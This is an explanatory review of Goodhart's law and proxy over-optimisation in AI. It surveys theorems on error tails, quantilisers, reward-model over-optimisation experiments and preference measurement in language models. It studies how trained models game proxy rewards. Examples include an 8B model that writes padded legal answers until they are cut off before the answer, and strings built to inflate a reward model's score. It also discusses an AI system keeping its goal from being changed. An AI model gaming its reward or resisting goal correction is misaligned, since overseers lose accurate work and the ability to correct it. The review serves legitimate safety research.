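With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works slightly better than it did with the normal error. The average goal peaks when the optimiser keeps a little under a tenth of the options, then falls almost to zero as selection gets harder. Yet the heavy-tailed proxy is better by the usual statistics, with an error variance of 0.75 instead of 1 and a correlation with the goal of 0.76 instead of 0.71. Correlation measures how well a proxy does across all options, so it is a poor guide to how well the proxy does on the few that an optimiser will pick.

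The reason is that a high proxy score is much weaker evidence of a high goal score when the error is heavy-tailed than when it follows a bell curve. An option with a proxy score above 10 might have a goal score of 0, which requires an error above 10, or a goal score of 2, which requires an error above only 8. Under a bell curve, an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one above 10, so a proxy score above 10 is very strong evidence of a high goal score. With the heavy-tailed error, an error above 8 is only about twice as likely as one above 10. The ratio falls to 1.06 for a proxy threshold of 100 and to 1.006 for a threshold of 1,000. A high score then provides almost no evidence about the goal, and the goal scores of the selected options are distributed much like those of options picked at random.

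To turn this into a proof, Kwa and colleagues also had to show that unusual goal scores don't shift the average. They split the possible goal scores into four regions. Very low scores are rare and need an even larger error to pass the threshold. Fairly high scores need a fairly large error as well, and that combination is less likely than one enormous error. Scores high enough to reach the threshold almost alone don't shift the average either, because the theorem assumes that the goal's tail is thinner than the error's, by a margin that grows faster than the threshold. That leaves the ordinary range of goal scores, where the ratio is close to 1.

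They also proved a converse. If the error's tail is thinner than every exponential, as a bell curve's is, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal score rises without limit as the threshold rises. This again requires the error and the goal to be independent.

In the case that Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", the expected value of the goal falls back to what it would have been without any selection. It can't fall further if the error is independent of the goal, because for any fixed error, passing the threshold requires the goal to exceed some level, which can't lower its average. So in this model, a powerful optimiser with a badly flawed proxy does no better or worse on average than a random choice from the options it started with. That is harmless if the options are ordinary business plans, but it might not be if they include everything that a very capable system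 could do to the world.

### Useless and harmful proxies

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) asked how well a proxy tracks the goal among the options that score highest on the proxy. In their weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero among these options, so more selection is useless. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative and more selection does harm.

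In their simplest example of the weak form, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. If an exponential error exceeds a given size, the expected excess is the same whatever that size is. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it therefore makes the errors larger but doesn't change the distribution of goal values. If the average error is 0.1, the expected goal value levels off at 0.90. Further optimisation doesn't improve it, but it is still far better than the average of 0.5.

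A power-law error, whose tail shrinks like 1/x³ or some other power of x, can produce the strong form. The higher the level such an error is known to exceed, the further above it the error will be on average. With a 1/x³ tail, the average excess is half the level. Suppose two options both have proxy scores above 10. One has a goal value of 0, so its error is above 10 and averages 15, for an expected proxy score of 15. The other has a goal value of 1, so its error is above 9 and averages 13.5, for an expected proxy score of 14.5. So the worse option scores higher on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that for small errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers can fall to about −0.5.

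How hard an optimiser can safely select on a proxy depends heavily on the tails of the goal and error distributions. Suppose the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, which gives an overall correlation of 0.995 between proxy and goal. If both distributions are normal, the proxy remains informative until the optimiser is choosing roughly the best option in 5 × 10²¹. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, narrowing the selection beyond about the top 10% may already be counterproductive. Under those same bounded-goal and power-law assumptions, a correlation of 0.99 allows safe selection of the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

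These figures don't hold in general, because the goal may also have a heavy tail. If its tail is thicker than the error's, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1, so the proxy improves as selection gets stricter. Even when the error has the thicker tail, the harm may begin only under very strict selection. In one of their examples, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, the harm begins only when the optimiser selects about one option in four million.

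They could not solve the case of a bounded goal and a log-normal error, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Their computations showed the expected goal rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, though they had doubts about the numerical accuracy. Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers this case and shows that the expected goal approaches its plain average as selection gets stronger, so the second rise, if real, must eventually reverse.

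### Errors that favour bad options

Once the error depends on the goal, selection can push the goal score far below its average. We can change the example with two bell curves so that one plan in 10,000 is a confidence trick. Each trick has a goal score of −10, and the errors for tricks have a standard deviation of 10 because tricks vary greatly in how convincing they are. Errors are still normally distributed with a mean of zero, both for tricks and for other plans.

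With 100 plans to choose from, a trick almost never wins, and the winner's goal value averages 1.8, as before. With 10,000 plans, the average is about 2.0 instead of 2.7. A million plans include about 100 tricks, and the highest-scoring trick has a proxy score of around 15, more than twice that of the best honest plan. The winner's goal value then averages about −9.9. Someone who tested the proxy on 1,000 random plans beforehand would have had a 90% chance of seeing no tricks.

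El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that such losses can be unlimited. In their construction, the goal ranges from zero down to minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker for worse options. Extreme proxy scores therefore come increasingly from terrible options, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The result requires both this pattern of errors and the absence of a worst possible outcome.

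El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender. The user has a fixed underlying preference, but each recommendation pulls their stated preference towards what they have already seen. The proxy is the satisfaction that the designers predict when they underestimate this habit-forming effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the recommender at random, and the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across these versions. The highest goal score was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a goal score of only 986. They describe the simulation as suggestive, not as evidence that real recommenders behave this way.

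Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined dependence more systematically. They first let the goal and the error follow a joint normal distribution with any covariance between them. The expected goal is then a fixed fraction of the proxy threshold:

(Var(goal) + Cov(goal, error)) / Var(proxy)

Suppose the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25. If they are independent, the fraction is 0.8. A covariance of 0.25 between them lowers it to 0.71, because better options then tend to have larger positive errors, so error makes up more of the score. A covariance of −0.25 raises it to 1.

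The numerator of the formula is also the covariance between goal and proxy. So if the two are positively correlated, the goal keeps rising however hard the optimiser selects, and dependence between goal and error can't reverse this. The result doesn't apply to the confidence tricks because, although each error is normal, goals and errors are not jointly normal.

Their second case pairs a goal whose worst possible value is zero with a heavy-tailed error, and large errors tend to come with low goal values. As the selection threshold rises, the expected goal falls to zero. It falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because only a very low goal value can then produce an error of a given size. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the chance of an error above x shrinks like 1/x², and to a sixteenth if it shrinks like 1/x⁴. The advice to prefer thin-tailed errors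 therefore depends on the error being independent of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also propose a finer classification.

| Type | As selection gets harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, independent thin-tailed error |
| Benign | The proxy stops being informative among the top scorers, but the goal still rises to its maximum | Goal and error both normal |
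| Weak | The expected goal stays below its maximum | Normal goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Large errors tied to low goals |

In the benign type, selection can still find excellent options after the proxy stops distinguishing between them. The top millionth of options in the first example are all excellent and have nearly equal proxy scores, but their goal values still vary by about 0.7 either way. The definitions of "strong" and "weak" also differ between papers. A bounded goal with an independent power-law error is strong in the 2024 sense but weak in the 2025 sense.

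### From the theorems to general-purpose AI

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people use for a wide range of tasks. It argues that a trained system can never do exactly what its developers want, because they can't write down everything they want and training doesn't produce a system that perfectly satisfies even the objective they did write down. Training falls short because a finite system can't represent every possible behaviour, its training data are only a sample, and training stops before it finds the best solution.

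Nobody can calculate the tail of the error, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. Maier and colleagues think the error is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the training objective leaves unconstrained. They therefore call the strong form, in the 2024 sense, a "plausible default" under continued optimisation. Since nobody can find in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, they recommend limiting it, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the system can represent.

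Their case that some gap always remains is convincing, but their conclusion depends mostly on the next step, from an unknown tail to a probably heavy one, which they support with judgement rather than proof. The theorems describe what happens under each kind of error but not how common each kind is. The recommendation also has a weakness, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a given limit comes before it. Still, a developer who can't tell a benign proxy from a harmful one has some reason to stop short of the maximum.

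### What the real errors look like

Whether hard selection leads to excellent, ordinary or terrible results therefore depends on the tails of the goal and the error and on how they are related. Researchers can't derive these facts mathematically, and observing them is hard. To learn about errors that occur once in a million options, researchers need millions of options and a trustworthy measure of the goal for each, which they lack when they resort to a proxy. Data from the middle of the distribution help little. For example, the two errors in the tables above have similar variances and similar correlations with the goal, but the average goal among the top millionth is 3.5 under one and 0.03 under the other.

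There are general reasons to expect either thin or heavy tails in the error. An error that is the sum of many small, independent mistakes will be close to normal, which suggests thin tails. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that feedback loops can generate power laws, which have heavy tails, and that a deployed algorithm often changes the environment that produces its future data. Kwa and colleagues found thin tails in the scores of two reward models, the learned proxies that developers use to train chatbots, but think future ones may differ.

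Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it "seems to be violated in practice". In the cases that worry people most, a feature of the option itself causes the proxy's error, as when a persuasive fraud gets a high rating because it deceives the rater. Such cases resemble the confidence tricks more than random noise, but nobody knows what share of a powerful system's options would be like this or how bad those options would be.

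Most of these results treat optimisation as taking a fixed list of options and discarding every one below a threshold. But training adjusts a system step by step, and a planner constructs options instead of drawing them at random, so either might find errors in the measure earlier or later than the threshold model predicts.

### Choosing at random from the top

If the danger comes from selecting too hard, an agent could select less hard. Jessica Taylor developed a precise version of this idea, the quantiliser, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. The quantiliser needs a trusted distribution over actions, for example the actions a human might take, each weighted by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the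 original weights.

The attraction is a guarantee that doesn't depend on which actions are harmful. Suppose that each action a does some harm h(a), which is zero or more, and that the trusted distribution chooses a with probability p(a). The quantiliser never chooses actions outside the top fraction. The actions inside it have a total probability of q, so their probabilities must be divided by q to add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and

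expected harm = sum of (new probability × h(a)) ≤ sum of (p(a)/q × h(a)) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% of a trusted distribution does at most 10 times that distribution's expected harm, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times. It reaches these limits when all the harmful actions are in the top fraction. Demski and Garrabrant compare the choice of action to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably fine, but a maximiser might pick the rotten one.

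In the example with confidence tricks, suppose the trusted distribution consists of the same random plans, one in 10,000 of which is a trick.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average goal of the honest plans kept | Highest chance of a trick under the guarantee | Actual chance in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 10% | 0.8% |

An optimiser that picked the best of a million plans would choose a trick 99% of the time. The quantiliser does far better than its guarantee requires, because most tricks aren't convincing. Once q falls to one in 10,000, the guarantee no longer limits the share of tricks, since all the kept plans could be tricks.

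MIRI also reports that quantilising is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. If a strategy must limit harm to 1/q times the trusted level whichever actions turn out to be harmful, it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely, because that action might be the only harmful one. The quantiliser gives the highest-scoring actions all the extra probability this allows, so no other such strategy has a higher expected proxy score.

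The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one human action in 50 would be disastrous if a powerful system took it, the guarantee gives no useful bound for a 1% quantiliser. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. They also worry that people will be tempted to lower q, since each reduction may appear to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

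Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and a likely reason is that the increases in probability multiply. If an agent makes ten choices in a row and takes each from the top 10%, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Choosing one complete plan at the start avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over complete plans.

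A satisficer might build a maximiser to reach its target. MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That condition holds for a distribution based on the behaviour of nurses, for example, but software engineers often build optimisers, so a distribution based on their behaviour would offer less protection. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds a successor.

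This safety comes with weaker performance. Going from the top 10% to the top 0.1% in the example doubles the average goal of the honest plans, from 1.2 to 2.4, but it also raises the limit on harm a hundredfold. A 1% quantiliser can apply at most 6.6 bits of optimisation pressure to the trusted distribution, however powerful the computer it runs on. The inequality that limits harm also limits success, because no good action can become more than 1/q times as likely. If one human plan in a million would cure a certain disease, a 1% quantiliser that works from human plans has at most one chance in 10,000 of finding a cure.

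## Controlled experiments on over-optimisation in AI systems

To train a chatbot, developers need to know how good its responses are, but training produces too many for people to judge them all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model then scores the chatbot's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is therefore a proxy for people's judgement, and the training process is the optimiser.

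Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving away from its starting behaviour, so training maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. For each response, divide its new probability by its old probability and take the logarithm, then average over the responses that the new chatbot gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A chatbot that gave only the top 1% of its old responses would have a divergence of 4.6 nats, which is the 6.6 bits of pressure that a 1% quantiliser applies. The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot close to the kind of responses the reward model learned from, where its scores are fairly reliable.

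### Replacing people with a gold model

Studying over-optimisation experimentally requires measuring true utility at many levels of optimisation pressure, which is expensive if people do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as true utility. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

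The experiments optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model over many small steps.

Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fit these curves:

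best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial gains and β how quickly they erode. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak.

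With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n does best when it compares about 1,400 responses, and it would have to compare about 200 billion to cancel the whole gain. Each extra nat of divergence requires almost three times as many responses, so best-of-n is a rather weak optimiser in practice.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That prediction is stronger evidence for the formula than the original fit, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit a lot of data by luck. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope.

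### What moves the turning point

In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because β fell smoothly as proxy size increased while α stayed about the same. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A better proxy therefore delays the fall in the gold score, but under the fitted formula the score still falls eventually if β is above zero.

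Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit a proxy much faster than a smaller one. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it wrote better responses to begin with. This is some evidence that capability and optimisation pressure are different things, but it comes from only two model sizes. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

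At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early. With either method, a developer would need to know roughly where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty's effect may be sensitive to the training settings.

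Independent errors that follow a bell curve can't explain the fall, because with such errors the gold score should keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even where it no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

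Their formula also suggests how much depends on the proxy staying fixed. Suppose developers stop k times on the way to a distance d, collect new comparisons and train a new reward model each time. Each stage then covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra term, βd ln k, is the benefit of refreshing the proxy. If every stage has the same modest length, each adds the same amount to the gold score, which never starts to fall. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions over repeated rounds. The result is consistent with the models in which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot does well if a human keeps updating its goal.

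The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so the experiment misses any errors that come from people's labels. People can prefer a response that only looks right. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture and may have made some of the same errors, in which case real over-optimisation could begin earlier than it does in the curves.

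### Why a small divergence can still allow a huge score

The KL penalty has a more basic problem when the proxy's scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while diverging arbitrarily little from its starting behaviour. This is a form of catastrophic Goodhart if true utility has a thin tail, because average true utility must then stay close to its starting value as the divergence approaches zero.

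The trick is to make a few extremely high-scoring responses slightly less rare. Suppose that a response scores above x on the proxy with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. The chatbot behaves as before except that, with probability 10/t, it gives a response that scores above t. Such responses score 1.5t on average, so this change raises the average proxy score by about 15 whatever t is. The table also gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, an alternative penalty that takes the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio.

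| Responses scoring above | Old frequency | New frequency | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 16.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

The gain is 15 points in every row, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero because the chatbot so rarely does anything new. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

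The theorem proves that such chatbots exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow without limit, which leaves room for true utility to grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on divergence. Once the average reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further within the cap is to make the rare exploits more extreme, even if ordinary responses get worse.

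If the errors are thin-tailed and independent of true utility, the penalty works, and gradually relaxing it raises true utility without limit. Developers can also avoid this failure by capping the reward, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to take into account the size of very large gains or losses.

### The tails of real reward models

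To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) with each model. They also had a chatbot generate 16,000 strings of more natural text, which they scored with Starling. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the chatbot's text looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

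Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chatbot's text, and the chatbot had almost no chance of writing it. Using it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence from the chatbot of over 13 nats. This is a far worse trade-off than the one in the table. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it can't rule out that some string has an extreme score.

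If the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment were thin-tailed and independent of true utility, the gold score shouldn't have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true utility, so the features that fool a proxy also tend to make a response worse. They give an example in which a little dependence is enough to break the guarantee that harder selection keeps raising true utility. The proxy is right on average at every level of true utility, but it makes thin-tailed errors when true utility is between −1 and 1 and is exact otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from that range, so harder selection can't raise average true utility above 1.

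### Best-of-n and penalised training under heavy tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, that best-of-n is less exposed to this problem than training with a KL penalty. They considered proxy scores whose chance of exceeding x shrinks at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to a scale factor. A bell curve has θ = 2, and the tail is heavy if θ is below 1. They proved that the average score of the best of n responses then grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from a thousand responses to a million multiplies this bound by 1.4 under a bell curve and by 4 if θ is 0.5.

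The difference comes from how each method treats rare responses. Picking the best of n responses can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, much as a quantiliser can't multiply a probability by more than 1/q. In the first row of the table above, the chatbot makes some responses ten million times as likely, yet this barely raises the KL penalty. Rényi divergence, by contrast, grows from row to row. Zhang and colleagues proved that with a Rényi penalty, a given divergence allows only a limited gain in the proxy score.

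These guarantees don't cover tails as heavy as 1/x³, although even with such tails the best of n responses scores only about ten times as high when n rises from a thousand to a million. More importantly, they limit how far the proxy score can rise but don't ensure anything about true utility. Best-of-n with a very large n still selects strongly for the proxy score, and it loses almost all its benefit when errors are independent and heavy-tailed.

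Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with newer models. They trained a Qwen chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters against a proxy reward model with 0.5 billion, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. To produce heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the chatbot moved further from its starting point, but with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it mostly rose and levelled off.

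Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would pick the same responses. But it harms reinforcement learning, because a few very large scores dominate the updates. A proxy can therefore become much more dangerous to train on even if it ranks responses as well as before.

The heavy tails in this experiment were artificial, but in a second experiment they arose from the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot to produce strings of tokens that a reward model with 8 billion parameters would score highly, whether or not they made sense as text. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties, both models' scores rose and levelled off. The Rényi penalties may have done better partly because they were stricter, since Rényi divergence of order 2 or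 more is never smaller than KL divergence and the experiments gave both penalties the same weight. Both experiments again used a model as the gold standard.

### Training a model to sound like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. A fixed rule automatically calculated the reward by counting citations, legal jargon and words. This reward was a deliberately incomplete proxy because it ignored whether the answer was correct, which Sahoo and Shenk measured separately.

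| Measure on 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, as a share of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The proxy score climbed throughout training, but accuracy fell, mostly because of missing answers. The instructions asked for the answer at the end of the response, and the system cut every response off at 256 tokens. The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, so the responses grew to the limit and were often cut off before the answer.

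The reward left out the answer, just as the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model omits some attributes. Each part of the reward had a ceiling, so the failure did not require unlimited scores. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, and they suggest testing this by running the trained model again with a longer limit. The answers it did give were slightly better, but that result is based on only 35 responses.

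How bad the result looks depends on how we value a missing answer. Sahoo and Shenk also used a measure that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On that scale, the figures in the table imply a fall from about 0.10 to 0.03. The fall is small because the model was little better than chance to begin with. A client who needed an answer might call this a collapse, but one who would have acted on a wrong answer might not mind much. A reward that checked for a correct answer would remove the incentive to give none, though it could have other flaws.

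### Keeping several quantities in balance

The proxies in these experiments all left something out or measured it inaccurately. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models would maximise one quantity even when the stated rewards favoured balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, attempted each of a set of simple text-only tasks 10 times, for 100 steps at a time. At every step, the model received a record of its past actions and a separate reward for each objective.

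In one task, the model harvested a crop that regrew faster when more of it was left. In another, it had to keep a bodily level near a target by eating, while random changes pushed the level up or down. A harder version had two such levels. In the last task, the model divided 10 units of harvest per step between two stores, with diminishing returns from each store and a penalty for imbalance.

Both models kept a single level near its target with little difficulty. With two levels, both sometimes drove one of them far beyond its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption by five units at a time and ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. At step 99, it earned 325 points for consuming 325 units and lost nearly 110,000 points for the excess.

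With two stores, both models tended to put everything into one. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with 110 and 120 units and finished with 1,076 and 154. Before any penalty for imbalance, its harvest rewards came to about 254 points, whereas an even split would have given about 337. When told outright that balance was beneficial, the models performed better but still sometimes failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini put everything into one store from the sixth step onward.

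It is hard to say how often this happened, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rate and chose their published examples to illustrate the failures. Some runs went well throughout. Averages could mislead because the runs failed at different times and on different objectives, but a count of failed runs would have helped.

They say the behaviour resembles that of a runaway optimiser. But the models were not maximising their rewards, since returning to balance would have earned far more. The extremes therefore did not come from successfully optimising a fixed utility function, and the runs support the argument about powerful optimisers only by analogy.

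Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may have continued the pattern of their own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. They may have defaulted to treating more as better, or to adding objectives together in a way that favours corner solutions. Long repetitive tasks might also push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour.

Imitation of past actions best explains the published runs. GPT-4o mini's consumption grew in steps of five like a number sequence, and in the crop task it repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units even when the crop was at its maximum, a rigid pattern that doesn't maximise anything. The explanation based on adding objectives fits less well, because adding up the displayed rewards would still have favoured balance in both tasks. A model would have to be adding the raw quantities instead. Running the tasks without the record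 of past actions would be a good test, since the current state contains enough information to do well.

### From a lower score to a worse world

The experiments on reward models provide causal evidence that optimising a proxy harder can eventually lower the true score. Gao and colleagues held the proxy fixed, changed only how hard they optimised it, and found that the gold score, their measure of the true score, rose and then fell. Incidents outside the laboratory rarely allow such a clean comparison.

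But the fall is only in the quality of text. Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average gold score to zero, so a negative score means that responses have become worse than the original model's. Their formulas eventually predict unlimited losses, although a useless response can do only limited harm. None of the systems could acquire resources, and the researchers could end a run whenever they liked. These experiments can't measure how good or terrible a society reshaped by an optimiser would be, because they withhold the options it might use to reshape one.

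The turning point was also easier to see in the laboratory than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers had a separate score to compare with the proxy at every stage of training. People who rely on a proxy because they have no better measure might pass that point without noticing.

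## Whether deployed AI systems pursue one fixed goal

In the reward-model experiments, researchers chose a proxy and training optimised for it. The third step of the argument is that a powerful AI system, once in use, will itself maximise one unchanging utility function. This doesn't follow automatically from how the system was trained, because selecting something for a quality doesn't make it pursue that quality. Breeders select cows for high milk yield, for example, but the cows don't try to produce as much milk as possible.

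### The argument from exploitation

The theoretical case starts from the idea that inconsistent preferences can cost someone money. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. If they start with tea, they will pay to swap it for juice, then the juice for coffee, then the coffee for tea. They are back where they started but three pennies poorer, and the cycle can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

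In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that can compare any two options, never rank options in a circle, and meet two further conditions on how they treat probabilities. Such agents choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that breaks these conditions can be vulnerable to money pumps or similar losses. Some argue that capable agents would presumably learn to avoid such losses, and so should come to look like utility maximisers.

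The theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about, and almost any behaviour maximises some function. A robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 for twitching and 0 for everything else. A more useful example is a trading program that copies a profit-seeking trader's next move if that move is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. Its utility function gives 1 for each decision that follows this rule. The program maximises this fixed function perfectly, but if the function scores each decision separately, the program gains nothing by taking over a bank. The argument for extreme outcomes requires a utility function specifically over the long-run state of the world.

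Chess programs show that a system can also optimise strongly within narrow limits. They play far better than any human, but they search only among legal moves, not among actions such as distracting an opponent or acquiring more computers.

An agent can even avoid exploitation without being able to compare every pair of options. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, and still couldn't if the Paris job paid £100 a year less. If she swaps the Paris job for the Rome job, and then the Rome job for the lower-paid Paris job, she has lost £100 a year without making a swap she disliked. She can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. She would then refuse the second swap, even though she still can't rank the Paris job against the Rome job.

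A defender of the original argument could say that her rule makes her act as if she had ranked the jobs, and that a long enough history of choices would fill in most of the gaps. But the resulting ranking covers only the options she has been offered, and its order depends on which offers came first. It doesn't give her a view about how the whole world should be.

In a 2022 essay, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, questioned the common assumption that a permanent goal sits in an outer layer of the system and directs all its other abilities. Humans, the only generally intelligent agents we can observe, don't appear to work this way. A physicist may give up physics for politics, or come to think that an old ambition was foolish, without becoming less capable.

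Humans are only one example, though, and they can't edit their own minds. An agent has a reason to keep its current goal from changing, since its future self would otherwise stop working towards it. An AI system that could rewrite itself might therefore settle on a fixed goal even if its goals shifted at first. Whether real systems are developing fixed goals is an empirical question.

### Measuring preferences with forced choices

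*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out whether deployed AI systems pursue one fixed goal. It gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and each model had to say which one it would prefer by answering A or B. Each pair was repeated several times in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose each outcome.

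They then fitted a utility function to the answers. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the more the model's answers resemble those of an agent with one utility function.

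Mazeika and colleagues ordered the models by their scores on a broad exam of academic knowledge and compared weaker models with stronger ones.

| Measure | Trend in more capable models |
|---|---|
| Preferences that run in a circle | Became rarer, falling below 1% of triples in the largest models |
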